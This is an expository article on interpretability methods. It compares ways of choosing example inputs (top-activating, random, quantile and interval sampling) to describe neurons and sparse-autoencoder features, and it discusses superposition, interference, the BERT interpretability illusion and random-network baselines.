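# Choosing example inputs for the analysis of neurons and learned features

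## Neurons, learned features and the ways to choose examples

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network, often one component at a time. A researcher picks a component, runs the network over a large collection of text or images (the corpus), and examines some of the inputs on which the component was active to look for what they have in common. The corpus may hold millions of passages, but a person, or a language model used in their place, reads perhaps forty. The component's apparent meaning therefore depends on which forty are chosen.

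### Units and their activations

The neuron, the most familiar component, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed function to it, and outputs a single number called its activation. In a language model, a neuron outputs one activation for each token (a word or part of one), and the value depends on the surrounding text as well as the token. In an image network, the input is an image or a patch of one.

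Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Each concept has its own direction, which is a particular combination of neurons. The overlap does little harm if each concept is rare, because concepts that share neurons then seldom occur together.

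Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example of polysemanticity without superposition. A network with a single on-off neuron must predict the next token in four mutually exclusive contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

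A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to undo the mixing. It rebuilds a layer's activations x as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in the input. Training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total size of the fᵢ, so that only a few entries from a large dictionary are non-zero at once. Each entry is a learned feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. A transcoder also uses a sparse dictionary, but it is trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer (the part of a language model that holds the neurons discussed here) from that layer's input. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders because the contribution of one feature to another splits into a part that varies with the input and a part that the weights fix. Learned features tend to mix fewer meanings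 than neurons do, but some still have several. The problem of choosing examples is the same for both, and "unit" can refer to either.

A histogram of a typical unit's activations has a tall spike at or near zero and a long thin tail to the right. For learned features the spike is extreme. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the activating share of the relevant contexts below 0.01% per feature. At that rate, somebody who read forty passages picked blindly from the corpus would have at most about one chance in 250 of seeing the unit active even once. Some units are rarer still: over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 15% of the features in one large SAE never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. (Neurons are less tidy here. Many have outputs that hover near zero without reaching it, so the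 researcher has to set a threshold for what counts as active.)

### From corpus to description

The standard analysis is to run the model over the corpus, store the unit's activations, choose some examples, write a short description of what they have in common, and score that description against further inputs. At first, people read the examples and wrote the descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* instead used GPT-4 to write descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. This is called simulation scoring.

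The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is a good example of the current form. They store activations over those 10 million tokens and choose forty activating examples of 32 tokens each. A language model reads the examples, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes the description. For scoring, they mostly use the description as a yes-or-no classifier instead of using simulation. They test whether a second model, given only the description, can tell activating text from the rest.

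This procedure needs one sample of examples to write the description and another to test it, and the two can be chosen by different rules. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws them from separate sets of articles. To write a description, the explainer model receives up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activating inputs. The test uses up to fifty activating examples spread across those quarters and fifty random inputs on which the feature is inactive. A harder version replaces the random inputs with ones on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires.

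Both draws matter. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied one part of the pipeline at a time and measured how much the scores changed. For simulation scores on a small language model, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The paper studied how repeatable the scores are and left open whether a repeatable score is also correct.

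### The schemes on one list

The schemes are easiest to compare on a small list. The table shows an invented unit's activation on twenty words, each of which appears in a sentence. The unit is active on sixteen of the words.

| Word | Activation | Group of equal count | Interval of equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 10.0 | 1 | 7.5–10 |
| Friday | 9.1 | 1 | 7.5–10 |
| Monday | 8.4 | 1 | 7.5–10 |
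| Thursday | 6.2 | 1 | 5–7.5 |
| March | 4.8 | 2 | 2.5–5 |
| October | 3.1 | 2 | 2.5–5 |
| Sunday | 2.2 | 2 | 0–2.5 |
| April | 1.9 | 2 | 0–2.5 |
| simmer | 1.6 | 3 | 0–2.5 |
| June | 1.3 | 3 | 0–2.5 |
| whisk | 1.1 | 3 | 0–2.5 |
| Saturday | 0.9 | 3 | 0–2.5 |
| fry | 0.7 | 4 | 0–2.5 |
| July | 0.5 | 4 | 0–2.5 |
| chop | 0.4 | 4 | 0–2.5 |
| boil | 0.2 | 4 | 0–2.5 |
| Wednesday | 0 | – | – |
| August | 0 | – | – |
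| river | 0 | – | – |
| because | 0 | – | – |

Suppose there is room for four examples.

**Top-activating examples** are the k inputs with the highest activation. Here k is four, and the examples are Tuesday, Friday, Monday and Thursday. The same corpus always yields the same four. A larger k adds inputs with lower activation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for image models, more examples cover a broader range of activation strengths and possibly more concepts. In this list, months first appear at k = 5 and cooking verbs at k = 9.

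**Random sampling** draws uniformly from all inputs on which the unit is active. One draw might give October, simmer, Saturday and chop. Ten of the sixteen active words lie below 2.5, so weak activations dominate, and about 27% of such draws contain none of the top four words. (Some authors use "random" for a draw from the whole corpus, inactive inputs included. The dataset that OpenAI released with its GPT-2 descriptions has top-activating text, random samples from several quantiles, and a completely random sample, all as separate sets.)

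**Quantile sampling** sorts the activating inputs by activation, divides the list into groups of equal count, and draws from each group. Drawing one word from each of four groups of four might give Monday, Sunday, June and boil. Every active word has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, as in random sampling, but the grouping guarantees that the sample is spread along the sorted list.

**Interval sampling** divides the activation range into intervals of equal width and draws from each. Thursday is always picked because it is the only word between 5 and 7.5. The other three picks are one of Tuesday, Friday and Monday, one of March and October, and one of the ten weakest words. Boil therefore has a one in ten chance of being picked, compared with one in four under quantile sampling. Half of the sample comes from activations above 5, although only a quarter of the active words are in that range.

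Quantile and interval sampling differ more as the tail gets longer. If Tuesday had scored 40 instead of 10, the quantile groups would stay the same. The intervals would each become 10 wide, so the other fifteen active words would all fall into the lowest one and the middle two would be empty.

Researchers are careless about the distinction between quantiles and evenly spaced intervals. Paulo and colleagues write that they follow Bricken and colleagues in sampling from quantiles, but Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 evenly spaced intervals. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sort activations into 20 "quantile bins" and then give each activation in a bin of n members the weight 1/n^0.9, to increase the share of rare strong activations. If the bins were real quantiles, n would be the same in all of them and the weights would have no effect, so the bins presumably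 have equal or nearly equal width.

Two recent set-ups are similar but group activations differently. *DECODE* (2026) uses twenty activating examples per feature, five from each of four activation quantiles. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) also takes five from each of four groups for its test inputs, but the groups are equal-width bands between zero and a maximum for the feature. Some bands contain fewer than five examples, so further top-activating passages make up the shortfall. These extra passages shift the sample back toward the highest activations, and the band-by-band analysis of recall excludes them.

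Inputs can also be chosen by importance-weighted sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and then gives the over-drawn ones less weight to correct for this. In one version, from *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), the chance of drawing an input is proportional to its squared activation plus a small constant. Ignoring the constant, Tuesday would be 2,500 times as likely to be drawn as boil. Clustered sampling groups the activating inputs by similarity and then draws from each group, so on this list it might take some weekdays, some months and some cooking verbs.

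**Non-activating inputs** are the remaining four words. A random draw from a real corpus would mostly produce words like "river" and "because", which are clearly unlike the unit's activating inputs. "Wednesday" and "August" are hard negatives because they resemble activating inputs but do not activate the unit.

### Precision and recall of a description

Anyone who reads only the top four words will describe the unit as "names of weekdays". That description could be wrong in two ways.

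Recall is the share of activating inputs that the description fits. Six of the sixteen active words are weekdays, so recall is 6/16, or 38%. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. The list has seven weekdays, and only Wednesday is inactive, so precision is 6/7, or 86%. Widening the description to "names of weekdays or months" raises recall to 11/16 (69%) and barely changes precision, which becomes 11/13 (85%). The description "any word" has perfect recall. Its precision is 80% on this list, but only because the list has so few inactive words; in a real corpus it would be close to zero.

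Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) express the same idea as a test of whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to a concept. "All" corresponds to perfect precision of the description and "only" to perfect recall, which is easy to get backward. Recall is also called sensitivity, but Bricken and colleagues use "sensitivity" for what is here the description's precision, because they treat the feature as a detector of some context rather than the description as a predictor of the feature. Their "specificity" (when the feature is on, the context is usually present) is the description's recall.

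Precision and recall both depend on the test inputs. Testing "names of weekdays" on only the four strongest words would give a recall of 100%. A test without inactive inputs can't measure precision, since every input that fits the description also activates the unit. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, similarly criticizes simulation scoring because a simulating model given a broad description could mark the word "stop" wherever it occurs and still get a high correlation. The group's alternative includes twenty random non-activating examples for each feature.

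### How top-activating examples became the default

People use top examples partly because they are easy to collect. A program can keep a running list of the k largest activations as it reads the corpus and discard the rest, whereas quantile sampling requires the full set of positive activations or a good estimate of their distribution. Top examples are also pleasant to read because their theme tends to be obvious.

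The practice of studying a neuron or feature through the inputs that activate it most comes from work on image networks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) trace it to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus looked at the image patches that most activated a given feature and Szegedy and colleagues found units that responded to semantically related images. Later studies used the method to find neurons for particular objects in natural scenes. It is still used for image models. *DUNE*, for example, starts from the top k image locations for each neuron.

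For text, there was also a practical reason to use highly activating examples. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from these examples than from random ones, and scoring on random text was awkward because neurons rarely fire on it. OpenAI also described good scores in terms of high activations. It reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it said meant accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

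Bricken and colleagues departed from the default in the same year because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when the reader sees only the top examples. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, however, think the focus on top examples is sensible for neurons, whose activations are often noisy. They see less reason for it with learned features, because SAEs and transcoders are trained with the aim of giving each feature one meaning, so the whole range of activation should be worth reading.

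## What a sample of activations can and cannot reveal

Whether a unit's lower activations are worth examining depends on what produces them. Before looking at any real unit, we can use a simple statistical model to work out what each sampling scheme would reveal under different assumptions.

### Activations as a mixture

Suppose a unit responds to several concepts. Take only the tokens on which it is active, and let π_c be the proportion of them that concept c causes. If f_c(a) is the distribution of activations that concept c produces, the unit's overall distribution is

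f(a) = Σ π_c f_c(a),

and among tokens with an activation near a, the share of concept c is

π_c f_c(a) / f(a).

(Paulo and colleagues mention a simpler mixture, with a spike at exactly zero for the inactive inputs and a single distribution for all the others. The formula above drops the spike and splits the rest by concept.)

The share of a unit's firings that a concept causes usually changes with the activation level a. A concept can cause most of a unit's firings and almost none of its strongest ones, or the reverse. Top-activating examples come from the far right end of the activation distribution f, so they show the shares only at that end.

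A sample can also miss a concept by chance. If the concept makes up a share q of the pool, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 36% for q = 5% and n = 20. A 95% chance of drawing at least one example requires about 3/q draws, or 60 for a 5% share and 300 for a 1% share.

### A unit with two concepts

In a constructed example, concept A activates a unit on 1,000 tokens, with normally distributed activations of mean 8 and standard deviation 1. Concept B activates the same unit on 20,000 tokens, also with normally distributed activations, of mean 4 and standard deviation 1. B causes 95% of the firings. At activation a, there are 20e^(24−4a) B tokens for every A token, and this ratio falls by a factor of about 55 each time a increases by 1.

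| Activation | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002% |
| 6 | 4.8% |
| 6.75 | 50% |
| 7 | 73% |
| 8 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.9998% |

The twenty strongest tokens all lie above about 10, so they are practically all A. The strongest B token reaches about 8, and roughly 500 A tokens rank above it. Anyone who reads only the top twenty will describe the unit as "A", a description with a recall of 1,000/21,000, or about 5%. The list is also unrepresentative of A, because it holds only the top 2% of A tokens. If those tokens share some peculiarity, such as all coming from headlines, the description will probably include it.

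Random sampling has the opposite problem. About 38% of samples of twenty draws, or (20/21)²⁰, contain no A tokens. Another 38% contain exactly one, which a reader could easily dismiss as a fluke. It takes 62 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing A at least once.

**Quantile sampling** does slightly better. Suppose the reader draws two tokens from each tenth of the sorted list. The top tenth has 2,100 tokens, of which about 990 are A, and the other nine tenths contain almost no A tokens. The probability that both draws from the top tenth miss A is (1,110/2,100)², or about 0.28.

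**Interval sampling** nearly always shows both concepts. Divide the range from 0 to 11 into ten intervals of equal width and draw two tokens from each. The top three intervals are nearly all A and the bottom five are nearly all B. On average the sample has 7.6 A tokens and 12.4 B tokens. The drawback is that A now makes up 38% of the sample, compared with 5% of the firings, so a reader who counts examples will think A is eight times as common as it is. (Weighting the draws corrects for this.)

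Interval sampling works well here only because A and B produce different levels of activation. If A had the same activation distribution as B but were rarer, it would make up 4.8% of the inputs at every level. All four schemes, including top examples, would then miss it with probability 0.38. To do better, the reader would need more draws or a way to group inputs by content.

### Why quantile and random samples look alike

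On average, quantile sampling gives the same mixture of concepts as random sampling. Suppose the reader draws n/m tokens from each of m groups. As with the twenty-word list, every active token is then as likely to be drawn as in random sampling, so the expected number of examples of a concept with share q is nq under both schemes. For A, this number is 0.95 out of 20.

What the grouping reduces is the variance. For random sampling, the variance of the number of A tokens is nq(1 − q). If q_g is A's share within group g, quantile sampling lowers this by

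(n/m) Σ (q_g − q)².

In the example, the variance drops from 0.91 to about 0.50. It drops most when a concept is concentrated in a few groups, and not at all when the concept is spread evenly along the sorted list. Finer groups help for the same reason. One draw from each of twenty groups would miss A with probability of only about 0.11, because A makes up 89% of the top twentieth.

The practical difference between random and quantile sampling is therefore likely to be small unless the quantile groups are narrow or the sample is very small. Consistent with this, Paulo and colleagues found that the descriptions a language model wrote from random samples and from quantile samples had very similar distributions of scores.

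### More text and longer tails

A larger corpus doesn't make the top list more representative. With 100 times as much text, there would be 100,000 A tokens and 2 million B tokens, and the cutoff for the top twenty would rise from 10 to about 11.5, where B is even rarer. Keeping the same fraction of tokens, now the top 2,000, would leave the cutoff at 10 and the mixture of A and B unchanged. More text helps find concepts that were too rare to appear in the smaller corpus, but they reach the top list only if they activate the unit strongly.

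However, the purity of the top list depends on the shape of the tails, and normal distributions have thin tails. Suppose A's activations start at 7 and B's at 3, and both fall off exponentially from there, with the same means and standard deviations as before. Above 7, the two curves fall at the same rate, so A's share stays at 73% however high the activation. The top twenty would contain about fifteen A tokens and five B tokens in a corpus of any size, and a careful reader would notice both.

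Since the activations of real units tend to have long tails, the version with normal distributions may exaggerate how much a top list hides. Far into the tail, a concept's mean matters less than how slowly its curve falls, so a concept with a low mean and a wide spread can dominate the top list once the corpus is large enough.

### Weak firings from interference

Every firing so far has had a meaning. Superposition predicts that many real ones don't. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that if concepts have almost orthogonal directions, one concept being active looks like others being slightly active. If concept j has strength x_j and a direction d_j of length 1, then a reading along the direction of concept i gives

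x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) x_j.

The sum is interference. An unrelated concept of strength 8 whose direction overlaps by 0.05 adds 0.4 to the reading.

A network can filter out some of this interference. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues add a constant to each reading and replace negative results with zero, so a negative constant removes small values. But suppressing the interference also shrinks the genuine values, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

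*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a toy example to show the trade-off in setting a single SAE unit's firing threshold. The unit's reading varies around zero when the concept is absent. With a threshold of zero, the unit reproduces the strength of the concept well but also fires on half of the inputs where the concept is absent. A threshold of 1 stops most of these false firings, but an ordinary unit then also measures its activation from 1, so the genuine values come out too low, and rescaling does not fully fix this. The paper proposes using one threshold to decide whether the unit fires and a lower origin from which to measure its activation. These units have a gap between zero and their smallest positive activation, and a random sample of their firings should contain less interference.

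Even rare interference can make up most of a random sample, because most text contains neither concept. If interference also makes the constructed unit fire on one token in 500, with activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, it adds 200,000 firings in a corpus of 100 million tokens. A and B then cause 21,000 of 221,000 firings, or 9.5%, so only about 2 of 20 random draws come from either concept.

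| Scheme, 20 examples | Average content | Chance of no A | Chance of no B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 20 A | 0% | 100% |
| Random | 0.1 A, 1.8 B, 18.1 interference | 91% | 15% |
| Quantile, ten groups | 0.1 A, 1.8 B, 18.1 interference | 91% | 1% |
| Interval, ten intervals | 7.6 A, 10.4 B, 2.0 interference | 0% | 0% |

Someone reading the random or quantile sample would see about eighteen unrelated tokens and might well conclude that the unit has no meaning. With random draws, it now takes 661 examples instead of 62 to have a 95% chance of seeing A. The list of top-activating examples doesn't change. Interval sampling loses only the two draws from its lowest interval, because all the interference falls there.

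That last result relies on interference being weak, which superposition doesn't guarantee. Elhage and colleagues measure how much a concept shares its direction with others by adding up the squared overlaps. Once the total reaches 1, some combination of other concepts can activate the unit as strongly as its own concept does. Suppose 25 other concepts are active at strength 8, each with an overlap of 0.05 and a random sign. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 8 × √25 = 2. If every token in the corpus were like this, and the sum were roughly normal, about 29 of the 100 million tokens would exceed 10 from interference alone, compared with 23 A tokens, so roughly half of the top examples would be noise. The top examples of real units usually have an obvious theme, so interference is presumably seldom this strong.

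Averages can hide the difference between weak and strong interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction of two learned features as

overlap × how often both are active × the average product of their activations when they are.

Suppose two pairs of features each have an overlap of 0.1. The features in the first pair are active together on 1% of tokens, with an average activation product of 1. Those in the second are active together on 0.01% of tokens, with an average product of 100. Both pairs get the same score, but a random sample would often include the first pair's interactions, at low activations, and almost never include the second pair's, which could still reach the top list.

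Training also affects which concepts end up sharing directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between them. In alternating interference, a high activation means concept A is present, and a low one means A is absent and an overlapping concept B is present. A nonlinear function can separate these fairly easily. Simultaneous interference is harder, because a medium activation (A alone) must be treated the same as a high one (A and B together) but differently from a low one (B alone). Toy models seem to tolerate alternating interference but avoid superposition that causes much simultaneous interference, so they can give overlapping directions to concepts that rarely occur together, such as particular sequences of words. If larger models do the same, the inputs that activate a unit weakly should often be unrelated to those that activate it strongly.

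### The case for each kind of sample

One argument for using top examples is that, under superposition, weak activations should mix many concepts, so including them mostly adds noise. Another is that strong activations contribute more per token. For example, a unit adds sixteen times as much to an SAE's reconstruction at an activation of 8 as at 0.5.

For some purposes this is enough. Suppose someone uses the constructed unit to detect A and ignores all activations below 7. The detector catches 84% of A tokens, and 97% of the tokens it flags are A tokens. The unit has a second meaning at lower levels, and most of its firings are interference, but neither matters for this use.

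The case for broad sampling is that weak firings are numerous and may carry a second concept. In the constructed unit, activations add up to 8,000 for A, 80,000 for B and 100,000 for interference. Squaring them first, which is closer to how an SAE's training measures its error, gives 65,000 for A, 340,000 for B and 67,000 for interference. B comes out well ahead of A on either measure, and A is the only concept that the top list shows. The size argument is therefore a decent reason to ignore interference but a poor reason to ignore B. (Neither total shows how much the activations affect the model's output, which takes intervention experiments to measure.)

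There is another reason not to dismiss B when the unit is a neuron. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when the concepts' directions are orthogonal, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. For example, if a neuron is at 27° to A's direction and 63° to B's, and both concepts have a strength of 8.9, its activation is about 8 for A and 4 for B. The network represents both concepts equally strongly, but B looks minor in this neuron because its direction is further from the neuron's. Other neurons carry the rest of B.

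This argument is weaker for a learned feature, because an SAE can learn directions that match the concepts. But if a direction it learns is slightly wrong, the feature will have the same problem.

### Telling interference from a second concept

If a unit is weakly active on B tokens, B might be a second concept, the activations might be interference, or the unit might be responding to weak evidence for its main concept. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, raise a similar possibility while discussing why different translations of a text share more active features as the text gets longer. They suggest that spurious activations might distort the comparison in short texts, with some features firing weakly because the model has low confidence and others because the dictionary is imperfect.

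Whether the weakly activating examples share a theme is one clue to why they activate the neuron. Interference from many concepts should produce a jumble of examples, while a second concept should produce a recognizable group, perhaps with its own hump in the histogram. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters, which fits additional concepts better than interference.

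Still, interference can produce a coherent group if a single common concept has a large overlap. A weak firing on a related concept may also be informative even if it is interference. Costa and Tolooshams cite work suggesting that related concepts, such as the days of the week, have directions that overlap in a way that reflects how they are related.

A better test is to remove the suspected source and see whether the unit still fires. For learned features, the formulas of Costa and Tolooshams give a way to do this. If unit i reads along direction w_i, and unit j has activation z_j and direction d_j, then unit j adds

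(w_i · d_j) z_j

to the input of unit i. For each weak firing on a B token, one can add up these contributions from all the other active units, together with unit i's own constant. If the total accounts for the activation, the firing is interference, and subtracting the other units' contributions should silence the unit. If the unit keeps firing at about the same level, its activation carries something that the other units do not supply, which is what a second concept predicts. The test can fail if the dictionary has no unit for B. There would then be nothing to subtract, and interference from B would pass for a second concept.

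Examples also can't show whether the model uses the weak activation. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature can fit its description well without the network using it. They cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. One can test whether the model uses the activation by deleting it on B tokens only. If B is a second concept that the model reads from this unit, the model's predictions should get worse in ways related to B. If the activation is interference, deleting it should not cause this damage and might help slightly. The effect has to be compared per unit of activation, because removing an activation of 0.5 will usually change the output less than removing one of 8, whatever the two activations mean.

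## Changing the corpus changes the apparent meaning

A corpus is a small selection of all possible text, so a unit can appear to mean different things in different corpora even if the researcher always picks examples by the same rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 with BERT, an early language model that turns sentences into vectors.

### Three meanings for neuron 221

BERT puts a marker at the start of every sentence, and researchers often take the marker's vector at the last layer as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treat each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron. They computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 from the question site Quora, 58,645 from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia as a whole, and 198,085 from online novels. Then they looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that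 activated a neuron most.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about what a song means. In the question-answering dataset, they open with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, someone takes a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who saw only one of these lists could describe the neuron confidently, but the three descriptions would have nothing in common.

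To find out how common this is, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random combination of the 768 coordinates), or sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
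|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 20 of 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Top of a random direction | 27 of 33 | 0 | 6 |
| Random draw | 4 of 29 | 14 | 11 |

The patterns in the top lists also covered more of the ten sentences, averaging 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random draws. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

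That average is based on few neurons. Only five of the 25 neuron lists came from Quora, so on these counts annotators read at most five neurons in all four corpora. The effect was also weaker in the novels, where both annotators found a pattern in three of six neuron lists and two of six random-direction lists. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

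### Why a random direction can have a coherent top list

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to this kind of annotator error. The other two causes they name are that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and that sentences close together in that space tend to be alike. A simple linear classifier could distinguish the four corpora with high accuracy from the vectors alone.

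A constructed example shows how these last two causes combine. Suppose a corpus covers 100 topics with 1,000 sentences each, and someone picks a direction at random. The direction is unrelated to the topics, so assume the topics' average activations along it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Sentences on the same topic have similar vectors, so assume their activations vary around the topic's average with a standard deviation of only 0.2.

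The highest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 and the next about 2.15. The ten strongest sentences on the leading topic then lie above roughly 2.97, a level that only about one in 55,000 sentences on the next topic would reach. The top ten therefore all come from one topic, and the reader sees an obvious theme even though the direction represents nothing in particular. If the two leading topics are closer together, the list has two themes. In a second corpus with 100 other topics, a different topic will have the highest average.

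The direct evidence for this mechanism in BERT is decent but not decisive. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a list's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The two sets of distances overlapped more for lists in which annotators saw a pattern, with an average score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for the other lists. Both scores are low, and the difference was clear across all corpora together (p = 0.0004) but not in either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone.

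Outliers are another possible explanation. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

None of this means that BERT has no meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept:

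- A global concept has a direction along which sentences about it become more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction too, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own, like the topics in the constructed example.

To look for directions, they sorted the sentences of each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut the list into fifths, and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. They did this for 915 tokens common in all four corpora. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four.

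A steady trend would appear by chance in 1.7% of pairs in one corpus, but in only about one pair in 13 million in all four independent corpora, so the observed 1.9% is good evidence of global directions. Still, about 93% of the trends found in one corpus are missing from at least one of the others. The tokens with the most trends were mainly ordinary words such as "is", "can" and "was", which are far from the topics annotators named.

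Top lists are a poor way to find such directions. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so its presence on the list may have little to do with the theme the reader notices. If a direction combines ten concepts, the top ten might contain one sentence for each and appear to have no theme.

### How far the BERT result generalizes

The study covers one kind of vector in one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too. They leave a proper study of earlier layers, other sentence models and vectors for individual tokens to future work.

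Neurons may have done no better than random directions in this case because they were coordinates of BERT's final vector. Inside an MLP layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives concepts more reason to line up with single neurons. BERT's final vector isn't the direct output of such a function, so concepts have less reason to line up with its coordinates. Neurons in an MLP layer might well beat random directions in the same test, but their apparent meaning could still change with the corpus, since only meanings that occur in the corpus can appear in the examples.

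One remedy is to use a corpus that mixes many kinds of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their analysis of GPT-2 and Pythia models may avoid the illusion partly for this reason. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing, and kept the twenty that activated each neuron most. Each of the 50 sets whose sources they report drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and the median was four.

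Their other argument is that they studied only "next-token neurons", whose output weights closely match one token in the vocabulary. The weights therefore give some evidence of what such a neuron does, whatever text the researcher reads.

Neo and colleagues concede that a neuron's strongest activations could all come from one kind of text, and they did not examine weaker activations. Counting the component datasets represented among the prompts doesn't rule out that most came from one of them, because nineteen prompts from one dataset and one from another count as two datasets.

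The BERT results suggest that a top-ten list from merged corpora would often come entirely from one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten sentences in one corpus with its top ten in another, and the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence on one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence on the other. Merging the two corpora in those cases would reproduce the stronger list unchanged and hide the meaning suggested by the weaker one.

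A mixed corpus makes a description less likely to reflect the quirks of one source, but it can hide meanings that a narrower corpus would reveal. Researchers can keep the benefit and avoid this loss by listing the top-activating examples separately for each source.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The random directions show that a coherent top list is not proof of a learned concept. However, they were directions in a trained network, and training may be what placed similar sentences near each other. A stricter control removes the training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

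- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice.

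Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens, and 100 of its features were sampled. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the feature descriptions and was also used for fuzzing, a test in which the model received text with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score curves of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the 70-million-parameter model, the randomized versions did noticeably worse than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its finding, which the abstract limits to "many settings".

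The likely reason is that a random network still gives a word a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. All of the feature's examples contain the word, so an accurate description is easy to write. To test for such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, but in the randomized models it was mostly lower and did not increase in this way.

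Individual features in the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed a similar difference between the trained and randomized versions. In the randomized ones, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained version had such features that still fit their descriptions well.

Choosing different examples would not change the description of a single-word feature, because its weak activations fall on the same word as its strong ones. The description is accurate at every activation level, but it doesn't show whether the network learned anything in order to produce the feature.

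In earlier work, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that their small models also show a gap, and that board games differ from language because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs capture more than a random network contains.

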